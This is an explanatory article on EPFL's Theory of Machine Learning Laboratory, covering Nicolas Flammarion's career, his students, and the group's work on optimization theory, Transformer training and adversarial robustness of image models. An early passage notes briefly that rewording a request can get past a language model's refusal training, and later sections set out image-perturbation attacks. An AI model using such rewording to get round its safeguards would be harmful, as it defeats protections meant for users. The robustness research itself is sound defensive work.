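# The Theory of Machine Learning Laboratory at EPFL: Nicolas Flammarion's career and the laboratory's history

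## The laboratory, its founder and its members

The Theory of Machine Learning Laboratory (TML) is a research group in the School of Computer and Communication Sciences at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Nicolas Flammarion, a computer scientist who came to machine learning through optimization, the mathematics of finding the lowest or highest value of a function, heads the group. Its members run experiments on neural networks and prove theorems about the algorithms that train machine learning models. They also test how easily outsiders can make trained language models misbehave.

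Much of this work starts from gradient descent, an algorithm for training machine learning models. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means looking for parameters that make the model's error on a set of examples small. Each step of gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. If w stands for the parameters, L(w) for the average error and η for the step size, a step replaces w with w − η∇L(w).

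With a million examples, each step of gradient descent requires a pass through all million. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs less computation per step because it computes the gradient on only a few examples drawn at random. This estimate is noisy, but on average it equals the gradient over all the examples. Engineers train nearly all modern neural networks with SGD or a variant of it. Theorists want to know how fast the steps converge despite the noise, and which solution they reach when many solutions fit the data equally well.

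Robustness, a separate matter, is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when its inputs change, whether by chance or deliberately. Maksym Andriushchenko gives a standard example in *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, the slides of a 2025 talk. An image classifier is 92% confident that a picture shows a cat, but after someone adds a tiny perturbation, it is 99% confident that the picture shows a vending machine.

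Large language models (LLMs) have a similar weakness. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then follow instructions, usually after further training. In one part of that training, called refusal training, developers teach the model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of such requests with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing. A user may still get an answer by rewording the request. Andriushchenko, who wrote his doctoral thesis in the laboratory, presents the two failures side by side in his slides and calls the safety guardrails of language models "also brittle".

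### Flammarion's career

Flammarion completed his doctorate in Paris on 24 July 2017. According to his EPFL staff profile, *Nicolas Flammarion*, the doctorate was from the École normale supérieure and his advisers were Alexandre d'Aspremont and Francis Bach. Bach's research team is a joint team of the school and INRIA, the French national institute for computing research. The thesis is about stochastic methods for least-squares regression, which fits a linear rule by minimizing the sum of squared errors.

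In 2018 the thesis won a prize that EPFL describes as the Fondation Mathématique Jacques Hadamard's award for the best doctoral thesis in optimization. According to the foundation's *PhD AWARD 2018* (2022), Flammarion shared the prize with Nicolas Bonifas, who had written on scheduling. Three French bodies concerned with optimization and operations research each appointed three of the nine jurors. The foundation's summary credits Flammarion with optimal algorithms for cases where only noisy gradients are available, as in SGD.

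He then went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral fellow with Michael I. Jordan, one of the central figures in statistical machine learning. EPFL gives no dates for the fellowship, but it must have fallen between the summer of 2017 and 2019, when EPFL appointed him as a tenure-track assistant professor, a junior post that can become permanent after an evaluation.

In 2021 he shared an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for work on acceleration, which uses past steps to make gradient descent converge faster. In 2024 he received a Trust & Safety Google Research Award, the first prize for safety research on his official record after two for optimization. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has since listed him in its Science of Trustworthy AI program (*Nicolas Flammarion*).

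The ETH Board, which governs the Swiss federal institutes of technology, decided at its meeting of 20/21 May 2026 to promote Flammarion to associate professor, seven years after his appointment (ETH Board, *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*, 2026). His EPFL profile still showed his old title in September 2026. The Board gave no starting date for his promotion, so either nobody had updated the page or the new rank had not yet taken effect.

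### When the laboratory began

The date of the 2019 decision has to be inferred from several EPFL announcements. EPFL's *Two IC professors appointed* (2019) announced Flammarion together with Anne-Marie Kermarrec, a specialist in distributed systems, but did not name the meeting at which the Board chose them. EPFL (2019) also published a list of eight appointees from across the institute, including Flammarion, Kathryn Hess Bellwald, Jérôme Waser and Dimitri Wyss. EPFL's *Two promotions to full professor and a new PATT at SB* (2019) dates the last three appointments to the Board meeting of 10–11 July 2019.

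The ETH Board's *21 new professors appointed at the two Federal Institutes of Technology* (2019) confirms that the meeting took place and produced 21 appointments, very probably including Flammarion's. Nothing suggests that EPFL's list of eight combines the results of two meetings, though this is possible.

EPFL's announcements give no starting date for Flammarion, although EPFL gave 1 August 2019 for Hess Bellwald and Waser and 1 September for Wyss. A portrait in EPFL's media library, *Nicolas Flammarion*, has a shooting date of 1 July 2019 and a caption with his professorial title. If he was appointed at the meeting of 10–11 July, the shooting date is more than a week before his appointment. Someone may have written the caption later or entered the first of the month as a placeholder. Either way, the portrait is weak evidence for when he started.

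Neither EPFL's 2019 announcements nor Flammarion's profile gives a founding date for the laboratory. His entry in EPFL's publication repository, *Flammarion, Nicolas*, lists TML as his main affiliation, also without dates. The earliest official trace is therefore his appointment in July 2019, which does not show that the group existed yet. The laboratory may have started in the second half of 2019 or in 2020, an estimate based on three of his students finishing in 2024 and on doctorates of this kind commonly taking four or five years.

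### Members and graduates

On Flammarion's profile, as it stood in September 2026, EPFL listed nine doctoral students, four of them graduates.

| Name | Role | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Flammarion | Head of the laboratory | Appointed at EPFL in 2019 |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Doctoral graduate | 2024 |
| Scott Pesme | Doctoral graduate | 2024 |
| Maria-Luiza Vladarean | Doctoral graduate | 2024 |
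| Aditya Vardhan Varre | Doctoral graduate | 2026 |
| Francesco D'Angelo | Doctoral student | Current in September 2026 |
| Hristo Georgiev Papazov | Doctoral student | Current in September 2026 |
| Mikhail Terekhov | Doctoral student | Current in September 2026 |
| Gizem Yüce | Doctoral student | Current in September 2026 |
| Oguz Kaan Yüksel | Doctoral student | Current in September 2026 |

This is a list of one professor's students rather than a staff list, and it includes no starting dates or postdoctoral researchers. Francesco Croce, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien and Etienne Boursier have all published with Flammarion and are the obvious candidates for former postdocs. The directory entry for EPFL's *Theory of Machine Learning Laboratory* includes a publication by Pillaud-Vivien with Flammarion and Varre. But co-authors can have different employers, and the profile gives no post for any of the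 three, so the table leaves them out.

According to EPFL (2025), D'Angelo began his doctorate in the group by studying the dynamics of neural network training, particularly weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's parameters small. As the field moved to large Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, he turned to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a trained network implements by analysing its internal parts.

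D'Angelo currently studies how Transformers do in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt with no further training. He uses synthetic tasks, artificial problems whose structure the researcher controls. He has a Google PhD Fellowship, which covers his salary for two years and gives him a mentor at the company.

Of the four graduates, Andriushchenko has the best-documented career. He took his master's degree at Saarland University and the University of Tübingen, advised by Matthias Hein, before coming to Lausanne. He received a Google PhD Fellowship in 2022, according to EPFL's *PhD and Industry Fellowship Laureates*, and also held a fellowship from Open Phil, a philanthropic funder. In his 2024 thesis, *Understanding Generalization and Robustness in Modern Deep Learning*, he examines why neural networks are easy to fool yet generalize well to data they have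 never seen.

The robustness half of the thesis includes methods that reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to cause errors. It also includes RobustBench, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, for comparing how well models withstand such inputs. The other half is closer to the theory in the laboratory's name and is about how SGD and related algorithms shape what a network learns.

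The thesis won EPFL's Patrick Denantes Memorial Prize for the best thesis in its computer science department. In December 2025 it also won one of the two main PhD Awards from ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers (ELLIS, 2025). The other went to Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zurich. Any European dissertation in artificial intelligence is eligible for the ELLIS award. According to EPFL, this was the second ELLIS award since 2019 for a student of its doctoral program in computer science.

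After his doctorate, Andriushchenko stayed at EPFL as a postdoctoral researcher. He then moved to Germany to lead a group that belongs jointly to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Tübingen AI Center. The Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* (2025) gives his starting date as 1 September 2025. In July 2026 the group's page, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment*, listed four doctoral students: Jeremy Qin, Ben Rank, Jeanne Salle and David Schmotz. They work on technical ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI, above all on aligning LLM agents (language models that act through software tools) with what people intend.

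He has also worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI safety institute. He says in Schmidt Sciences' *Maksym Andriushchenko* that his work with the two companies included red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. He adds that DeepMind, xAI and others have used benchmarks he helped to write. He led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

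In the slides of his 2025 talk, he sums up his doctorate as robustness and generalization, and the "last 2 years" as safety in LLMs. He therefore turned to safety around 2023, while still a doctoral student in Flammarion's group in Lausanne and well before he had a safety group of his own.

The EPFL profile does not list where Pesme, Vladarean and Varre went after leaving the laboratory. Andriushchenko's path is only one case out of four, and the one that institutions had most reason to publicize, so it should not be taken as typical.

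### From sampling procedures to language models

EPFL and the ETH Board have publicly described Flammarion's research twice, at his appointment and at his promotion, and the two descriptions share almost no topics. In 2019 EPFL wrote that he worked on the "design, analysis and optimisation of sampling procedures for machine learning". This phrase is loose and may refer to the random draw of examples in SGD, or to the neighboring subject of algorithms that generate random points from a probability distribution. Both meanings concern the mathematics of algorithms, and the description does not mention robustness, safety or language.

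In 2026 the ETH Board described the aim of his research as "a solid scientific basis for AI language models". The Board said this basis should make the models cheaper, more reliable, more efficient and more secure. It added that he "also addresses ethical issues". EPFL (2026) published the same text.

His official biographies changed more gradually. The older one, still in EPFL's research directory, places his work at the intersection of machine learning, statistics and optimization. The last prize it lists is the one from 2018, so EPFL probably wrote it before the NeurIPS award at the end of 2021. The 2026 profile keeps nearly the same sentence and adds one about tools that improve the understanding of machine learning and increase its "robustness and usability".

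The two announcements are publicity, and the contrast between them is likely to be sharper than the change in the research itself. In the summer of 2019, language models were a specialty within computer science and a press officer had little reason to mention them, whereas by 2026 it would have been odd to leave them out. Still, the 2024 Google award and the change of direction in two doctorates also suggest a shift towards language models, and neither depends on a press office's choice of words.

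In 2026 the Board still described Flammarion's research as combining theoretical principles with algorithmic practice. When Andriushchenko and D'Angelo received their awards in 2025, one for work on robustness and generalization and the other for work on interpretability, Flammarion told EPFL that the awards highlight "how important it is to ground today's AI progress in theory".

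## Theorems about training algorithms

Least-squares regression, the subject of Flammarion's thesis, is one of the simplest training problems. Its error function is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so gradient descent with small enough steps always converges to that point, and the interesting question is how fast it does so.

### Averaging and acceleration

Acceleration and averaging are two classic changes to gradient descent that help in different situations. Acceleration, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983, computes the gradient at a point slightly further along the direction of the last step. With exact gradients, it cuts the excess error (the gap to the lowest possible error) after n steps from order 1/n to order 1/n², but noise in the gradients easily spoils this gain. Averaging runs gradient descent as usual and returns the mean of all the points visited, so the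 noise in individual steps largely cancels out.

On quadratic functions, the two are the same algorithm with different step sizes, as Flammarion and Bach (2015) show in *From Averaging to Acceleration, There is Only a Step-size*. Take one parameter w with solution w\*, and let h be the curvature of the bowl. If eₙ = n(wₙ − w\*) is the remaining distance after n steps, multiplied by n, then both methods follow the rule

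eₙ₊₁ = (1 − η₁h)eₙ + (1 − η₂h)(eₙ − eₙ₋₁).

In this second-order recursion, each value depends on the two before it. Setting η₁ = 0 gives averaging, η₁ = η₂ gives Nesterov's method, and η₂ = 0 gives the heavy-ball method, an older form of momentum.

Because of the factor n, if eₙ stays bounded, the distance wₙ − w\* shrinks like 1/n and the excess error like 1/n². Proving these rates therefore only requires checking that the recursion is stable, which depends on the eigenvalues of a 2×2 matrix. With many parameters, the problem splits into one such recursion for each principal direction of the bowl. For averaging, the bound on eₙ becomes useless in directions where the bowl is nearly flat, and the guaranteed rate is only 1/n.

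With noise of the kind that arises in least-squares regression, the error due to the starting point shrinks at rate 1/N² over N steps of Nesterov's method, but the bound on the error due to noise does not shrink to zero. Averaging reduces both errors at rate 1/N. Flammarion and Bach found settings in between, with rates 1/N²⁻ᵃ for the starting point and 1/Nᵃ for the noise, for any a from 0 to 1.

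Dieuleveut, Flammarion and Bach (2016), in *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger Convergence Rates for Least-Squares Regression*, got rid of this trade-off by averaging the points that the accelerated method visits. They bound the expected excess error by

36D²/(η(n+1)²) + 8τ²d/(n+1),

where D is the distance from the start to the solution, τ² measures the noise and d is the number of parameters. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 divides the starting-point term by about 100 and the noise term by about 10. Both orders are the best possible, although for the 1/n² term this holds only while n is no larger than d.

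A limitation of both papers is that they assume additive noise, which does not depend on the current parameters. In ordinary SGD, the noise from drawing one example grows as the parameters move away from the solution. Additive noise fits an intermediate case in which one already knows the covariance of the inputs. The new method also did well with ordinary SGD noise in the 2015 simulations, but the only bound Dieuleveut and colleagues proved for that noise covers averaging without acceleration.

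### Sampling and optimization at Berkeley

At Berkeley, Flammarion worked on functions with many valleys, where following the slope downhill may not lead to the lowest point, as it would in a bowl-shaped function. *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares two tasks for such a function U. Optimization looks for the lowest point of U. Sampling draws random points x with probability density proportional to e^(−U(x)), so that low points come up more often. Statisticians use sampling when they want a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best one.

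The comparison covers functions that can have any number of valleys inside a ball of radius R but curve upwards everywhere outside it, with curvature at least m. The gradient must also change no faster than a constant M allows. The sampler is the Langevin algorithm, which is gradient descent with Gaussian noise of variance 2η added at each step. To come within ε of the target distribution, it needs at most on the order of

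e^(32MR²) · (M/m)² · (d/ε²) · ln(d/ε²)

steps. With M, m and R fixed, this is nearly linear in the dimension d.

For optimization, every algorithm that queries values and derivatives needs at least on the order of (MR²/ε)^(d/2) steps on some functions in the class, where ε is now how far the value found may exceed the minimum. If MR²/ε is 4, this is 2ᵈ, about a million in 20 dimensions and a trillion in 40.

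The proof of the lower bound places the minimum in one of exponentially many small balls, and a query in one ball gives no information about the others. The proof for the sampler replaces U with a convex function that differs from it by a bounded amount. Sampling from the convex function is fast, and the bounded difference slows sampling by at most a factor that depends on MR² but not on d.

The sampler avoids the exponential amount of computation because it does not have to find a deep but narrow valley, which contains very little of the probability. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that, under their assumptions, the whole irregular region has little probability in high dimensions. With weaker assumptions, they still get a polynomial amount of computation, of order d³/ε².

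So the title compares how much computation two different tasks take. Sampling does solve the optimization problem if one sharpens the distribution until nearly all its samples lie close to the minimum. *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization* (2019) states this folklore result precisely. But the sharpening required grows with d, which makes the Langevin algorithm's bound exponential too. The comparison also depends on R, the size of the irregular region. Plain gradient descent is faster than sampling when R = 0, and the bounds are again better for optimization once R reaches the order of d.

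### Acceleration in random time

At EPFL, Flammarion returned to acceleration in the work that won the 2021 NeurIPS award. Nesterov's method alternates gradient steps with mixing steps, which blend several running points with weights from an awkward recurrence. In *A Continuized View on Nesterov Acceleration for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Even, Berthier and colleagues (2021) mix the points continuously and take gradient steps at random times, on average one per unit of time.

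Their method keeps two points, x and z. In general each drifts towards the other, but when the function is merely convex, z stays still between gradient steps while x moves towards it at rate 2/t. At random times, both points take a gradient step, using the gradient at x, with step size 1/M for x and t/(2M) for z. The expected excess error at time t is at most 2MD²/t², where D is the initial distance from z to the solution x\*. The expected number of gradient steps by time t is t, so this matches Nesterov's 1/n² rate.

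Randomness makes the proof short. Consider the quantity

Φ(t) = t²(f(x) − f(x\*)) + 2M‖z − x\*‖²,

which equals 2MD² at the start. The chance of a gradient step in the next instant does not depend on the past, so ordinary calculus applies to the average of Φ. With the step sizes above, its rate of change is at most the average of 2t[f(x) − f(x\*) − ∇f(x)·(x − x\*)], and convexity means that the bracket is never positive. The average of Φ therefore never rises, and dividing by t² gives the bound.

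Earlier continuous-time versions of acceleration let the step size shrink to zero, so a computer could only run them approximately. Here the mixing has an exact formula, so a computer can jump from one random time to the next without error. The result is Nesterov's recursion with random weights.

The method is useful in gossip problems, where the nodes of a network compute the average of their numbers by exchanging values only with neighbors, at random times. Standard acceleration requires a count of all exchanges across the network, which is not available to any node. The method uses the time instead, which each node can get from a clock. On a ring of m nodes, this reduces the time needed from order m³ to at most order m². It gives no speedup on a network where every node is connected to every other.

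The accelerated results in the thesis work do not cover SGD noise that grows with distance from the solution. Even and colleagues also handle this case, but only for least-squares problems where some choice of parameters fits every example exactly. All the guarantees in their paper assume convexity, so they do not apply to neural networks.

### Which solution SGD reaches

The results so far concern how fast algorithms reach the same solution. When a model has more parameters than examples, many parameter settings usually fit the data perfectly, and a training algorithm's tendency to pick one over the others is called its implicit bias.

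Suppose there is one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 2. A linear rule with coefficients b₁ and b₂ fits it whenever b₁ + 2b₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.8). A sparse solution, which uses only one input, is (0, 1). Ordinary linear regression started from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8), with or without noise from random sampling.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, change only how the model stores its coefficients. In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient is bᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and training adjusts u and v, which all start at the same value α. The predictions are still linear in the inputs, but training takes a different path. Researchers already knew that gradient descent with tiny steps ends at the exact fit that minimizes

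φ(b) = ¼ Σᵢ [bᵢ arcsinh(bᵢ/2α²) − √(bᵢ² + 4α⁴)].

For large α, this amounts to minimizing the sum of squares, and for small α the sum of absolute values, which favors sparse solutions. In the example, the formula gives these results:

| Initialization scale α | b₁ | b₂ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

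Each uᵢ grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input. When they all start small, the coefficient with the larger input becomes much larger than the other before the error reaches zero.

The new result is that SGD noise acts like a smaller α. In a continuous-time model of SGD, training ends at the minimizer of the same φ, but with each coefficient's α replaced by

αᵢ′ = α · exp(−2η cᵢ ∫ L dt),

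where cᵢ is the mean square of input i and the integral adds up the training error over the whole run. The slower the error falls, the larger the integral and the sparser the solution.

This is because a single SGD step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − q and vᵢ by 1 + q, where q is proportional to the error on the chosen example. The step therefore multiplies their product, which starts at α², by 1 − q². Exact gradient descent with infinitesimal steps doesn't change the product, but sampling noise keeps shrinking it until the error reaches zero.

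If noise lowered α from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example, the solution would move from (0.10, 0.95) to (0.01, 0.995). This is a simplification because a single training example produces no sampling noise, and with more training examples α would generally shrink by different amounts for different coefficients.

The full proof tracks the gradient of φ instead of the coefficients. Even with the noise, that gradient moves only along combinations of the training inputs. This property, together with an exact fit, is the condition for a minimum of φ among the exact fits. Showing that the noisy process converges was harder. In an experiment with 40 examples, 100 coefficients and 5 nonzero true values, Pesme and colleagues computed the effective scale from an SGD run, then ran exact gradient descent from that scale and reached nearly the same solution.

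The theorem requires squared error, a small step size and data that some rule fits perfectly. The paper also states that the SGD solution always generalizes better, which overstates the result. The theorem establishes only a smaller effective α, which should help when few inputs matter but can hurt when many do.

### Plateaus and attention in Transformers

The laboratory's recent theoretical work applies similar tools to Transformers. A Transformer's central component is the attention head, which assigns weights to positions in the text and outputs a weighted average of the information at those positions. During training, a Transformer's error often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

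In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain such plateaus for a task in which each sequence follows its own random rules, which the model must infer from the sequence itself. For example, to predict the letter after A B A C A B A, a unigram estimator uses the letter counts and assigns probability 4/7 to A, 2/7 to B and 1/7 to C. A bigram estimator uses the letters that followed the earlier A's, which were B, C and B, and assigns probability 2/3 to B and 1/3 to C. A trigram estimator uses the letters that followed earlier occurrences of B A. The only one was followed by C, so it assigns probability 1 to C.

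If the next letter depends on the previous two, the trigram estimator is the right one for long sequences, and the unigram and bigram estimators are "sub-n-grams". Varre and colleagues construct parameters that make a simplified two-layer Transformer compute each of these estimators. The first layer retrieves earlier letters, and the second finds matching places in the sequence and averages the letters that came next. They prove that the gradient at these parameters tends to zero as the sequence length and the attention parameters grow without limit.

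At the bigram point, the model's response to a small parameter change depends only on the last letter. Its prediction may be too low for sequences ending in B A and too high for those ending in C A, but the errors cancel across all sequences ending in A. Using the second-to-last letter would improve the model's predictions, but one head must copy that letter and the next layer must use it, and either change alone has no effect.

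Each training step is proportional to the gradient, so a model near such a point barely moves, and its error curve is flat until noise or the curvature of the error function carries it away. In an experiment with five letters and sequences of length 32, both heads first spread their attention evenly, then focused on the previous letter, and finally one shifted to the letter before that. The theorem does not show that training must visit these points or how long it stays there. It also assumes infinitely long sequences, and for finite ones it is unclear which estimator a Transformer learns.

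Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, study how training moves between plateaus. In their task, the next token depends on 12 earlier positions, divided into three groups of unequal importance. The model's three attention heads all learned the most important group first. Then one moved to the next group while the others compensated, until each head had its own group. When the attention parameters all started at zero, the heads remained identical and the model never learned more than the first group. Models trained on less data went through fewer stages.

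The proofs cover a simplified regression version with unlimited data, one position per group and heads that start nearly identical. The order of learning may be less regular in other settings. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a small Transformer learned the parts of a task abruptly, but in an order that changed with the random seed. Both findings can hold if importance sets the order only when the parts differ enough in importance. When Yüksel and colleagues made the groups equally important, random differences at the start of training determined which group was learned first.

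The correct answer in these tasks requires attention to a few positions. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) ask in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* whether attention would become concentrated even if the task didn't require it. Their model has one adjustable vector per position and outputs a weighted average of these vectors. The weights come from softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Evenly spread weights could produce the right output just as well as a single large weight.

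They prove that under logistic loss, a standard error measure for classification, and with equal initial weights, one weight tends to 1 and all the others to 0. The position with the most weight receives the largest update to its vector, which makes it more useful and increases its weight further. This feedback could explain attention sinks, single tokens (often the first in a text) that receive much of a model's attention for no obvious reason. The concentration may be slow, because the proven bound on the other weights falls only like 1/log t. The model also has a single fixed target and leaves out sampling noise and adaptive step sizes.

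### Are the models too simple?

These models are simpler than the networks used in practice. Diagonal linear networks make linear predictions, and the Transformers have one or two layers and learn artificial languages. Pesme and colleagues argue that diagonal networks are useful "despite their simplicity" because they already show how initialization, step size and surplus parameters affect training. These effects do not appear in ordinary linear regression, as the example with two coefficients shows. Pesme and colleagues leave open whether the accumulated training error also controls the bias of SGD in more general networks.

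The Transformer papers have somewhat better evidence because they also include experiments on less simplified models. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same stages with and without standard components such as layer normalization. In the softmax paper, Varre and colleagues trained small Transformers on a copying task. An attention sink appeared with softmax but not with two alternatives that do not force the attention weights to add up to one.

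These tests still use small models and artificial data. They make a mechanism plausible but do not show that it is the main cause in a large language model, where other mechanisms could be responsible. For example, other researchers have argued that large models need attention sinks to stop the representations of different tokens from becoming too similar. The softmax theorem shows that sinks can arise without this need, but it does not establish which explanation accounts for the sinks in a given model.

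## Controlled experiments on neural networks

Besides proving theorems, the laboratory tests explanations by training many networks that differ in only a few respects and comparing the results. It has used this approach since 2020, first on image classifiers and later on language models.

### Robust image models

With δ for the alteration to an image, adversarial training looks for parameters w that minimize the average, over images x with labels y, of

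max L(x + δ, y; w) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

With ε = 8/255, each color value on the 0 to 255 scale may change by at most 8. The usual way to find a harmful δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the error. Ten steps add ten gradient computations to each training step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL), which would be the most harmful change allowed if the error were a linear function of the image.

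FGSM training can fail abruptly, a problem other researchers had named catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked this failure in a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy against the stronger PGD attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against the one-step FGSM attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

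Earlier work had recommended starting FGSM from a random point, on the theory that training needs a variety of altered images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by reducing the variety in PGD, forcing every color value to change by exactly +ε or −ε. Accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so the variety was unnecessary. They argued that the random start helps only because it makes the alterations smaller on average. When they stopped training before any collapse, FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 reached 45.4% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with the random start.

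Their own explanation is that the error stops being close to linear in the image, so a single step no longer finds the harmful alterations. They measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. It equals 1 for a linear function and fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. In a tiny network with four filters, one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filter in the deep network.

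The remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus this cosine to the training error. The table gives average accuracy against PGD over five training runs on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, two steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

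GradAlign prevents the collapse, but it makes FGSM training about three times slower. At ε = 8/255, two-step PGD alone slightly outperforms FGSM with GradAlign, so GradAlign is useful mainly for larger alterations. The reported results are also somewhat inflated, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, plain FGSM did not collapse at any ε they tried (up to 6/255), and GradAlign had no clear benefit.

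AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, reduced the GradAlign networks' accuracy at ε = 16/255 from 28.9% to 20.6%. A network that withstands one attack on an image may still fail under another, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is always an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a defense seem more robust than it is.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the common standard for a public leaderboard. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the previous ones failed. Three use gradients, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs. The leaderboard excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop inside the prediction step, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making a network more robust.

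The standard exposed some large overestimates. One defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a few restarts of one of its component attacks reduced it to 7.4%. By 2021 the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 66.56% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and the top entries were still variants of PGD training. The entries differ in size, data and training method all at once, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where attackers are not limited to tiny changes.

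*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, but notes that it contains no ordinarily trained networks for comparison. *VanillaBench* adds these and finds that recent robust networks come closer to their accuracy than early ones did, though the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

Newer work in this line protects one component of a larger system, the discrete image tokenizer. The tokenizer turns an image into a sequence of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that a language model can process images much as it processes words. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026), Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues attacked tokenizers by altering images to push the vectors as far as possible from their original values, which requires neither labels nor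 access to the language model. They then trained the tokenizer to give altered images nearly the same vectors as the originals, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

Training made a tokenizer called UniTok more robust but, as in earlier work, reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The original version averaged 84.1% accuracy across three classification datasets on unaltered images and 0.0% at ε = 2/255. Training at ε = 8/255 raised accuracy at ε = 2/255 to 65.1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 77.8%. Training at ε = 16/255 gave lower accuracy than this on both. A language model that answers questions about images also became more robust without being retrained: its accuracy at ε = 2/255 rose from 10.0% to 47.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 66.9% to 59.1%.

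Bhagwatkar and colleagues also adversarially trained a whole classifier with labels, using another tokenizer, TiTok. This did better than the label-free method on the task it was trained for (79.4% against 64.4% at ε = 2/255). But when they used the resulting tokenizer for image-text retrieval, accuracy on unaltered inputs was 15.2%, against 60.4% for the label-free method. They attribute the difference to overfitting to the training task. The two methods also used different values of ε and updated different parts of the system, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of labels.

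Rounding a vector to the nearest list entry also has zero gradient almost everywhere, one of the obstacles that Croce and colleagues excluded from their leaderboard. Bhagwatkar and colleagues follow the common practice of ignoring the rounding step when they compute gradients, but a better attack might still lower their figures.

### Flat minima and weight decay

Other experiments concern generalization to new data that nobody has tampered with. A popular idea is that training should end in a flat part of the error function. The error on new data is a slightly shifted version of the error on the training data, and in a flat valley a small shift matters little. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is the largest increase in error that a small parameter change can cause:

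max L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

This definition can assign different sharpness to models that make the same predictions. Suppose a model predicts u·v·x. The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give identical predictions, but adding 0.1 to v changes u·v from 1 to 1.1 in the first case and from 1 to 2 in the second. Adaptive sharpness fixes this by allowing each parameter to change only in proportion to its size.

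Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, asked whether adaptive sharpness predicts the test error of modern networks. They used a rank correlation that is +1 if the sharper of any two networks always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower. Three collections of networks came from other researchers:

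- Among 56 image Transformers, with ImageNet test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, sharpness did not predict which had the lowest ImageNet error. On unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches, flatter versions did consistently worse.
- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

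These networks may have been too large, or their training may have stopped too far from a minimum, so Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 image Transformers on CIFAR-10 and considered only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets that shared the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), sharpness did predict test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 under one definition of sharpness and −0.36 under another. For the Transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

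The likely reason is that sharpness mostly reflects the step size used in training. Larger steps lead to flatter solutions and often help when a ResNet learns from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features the network already has. Flatness is therefore associated with good results in training from scratch and bad results in fine-tuning, without necessarily causing either.

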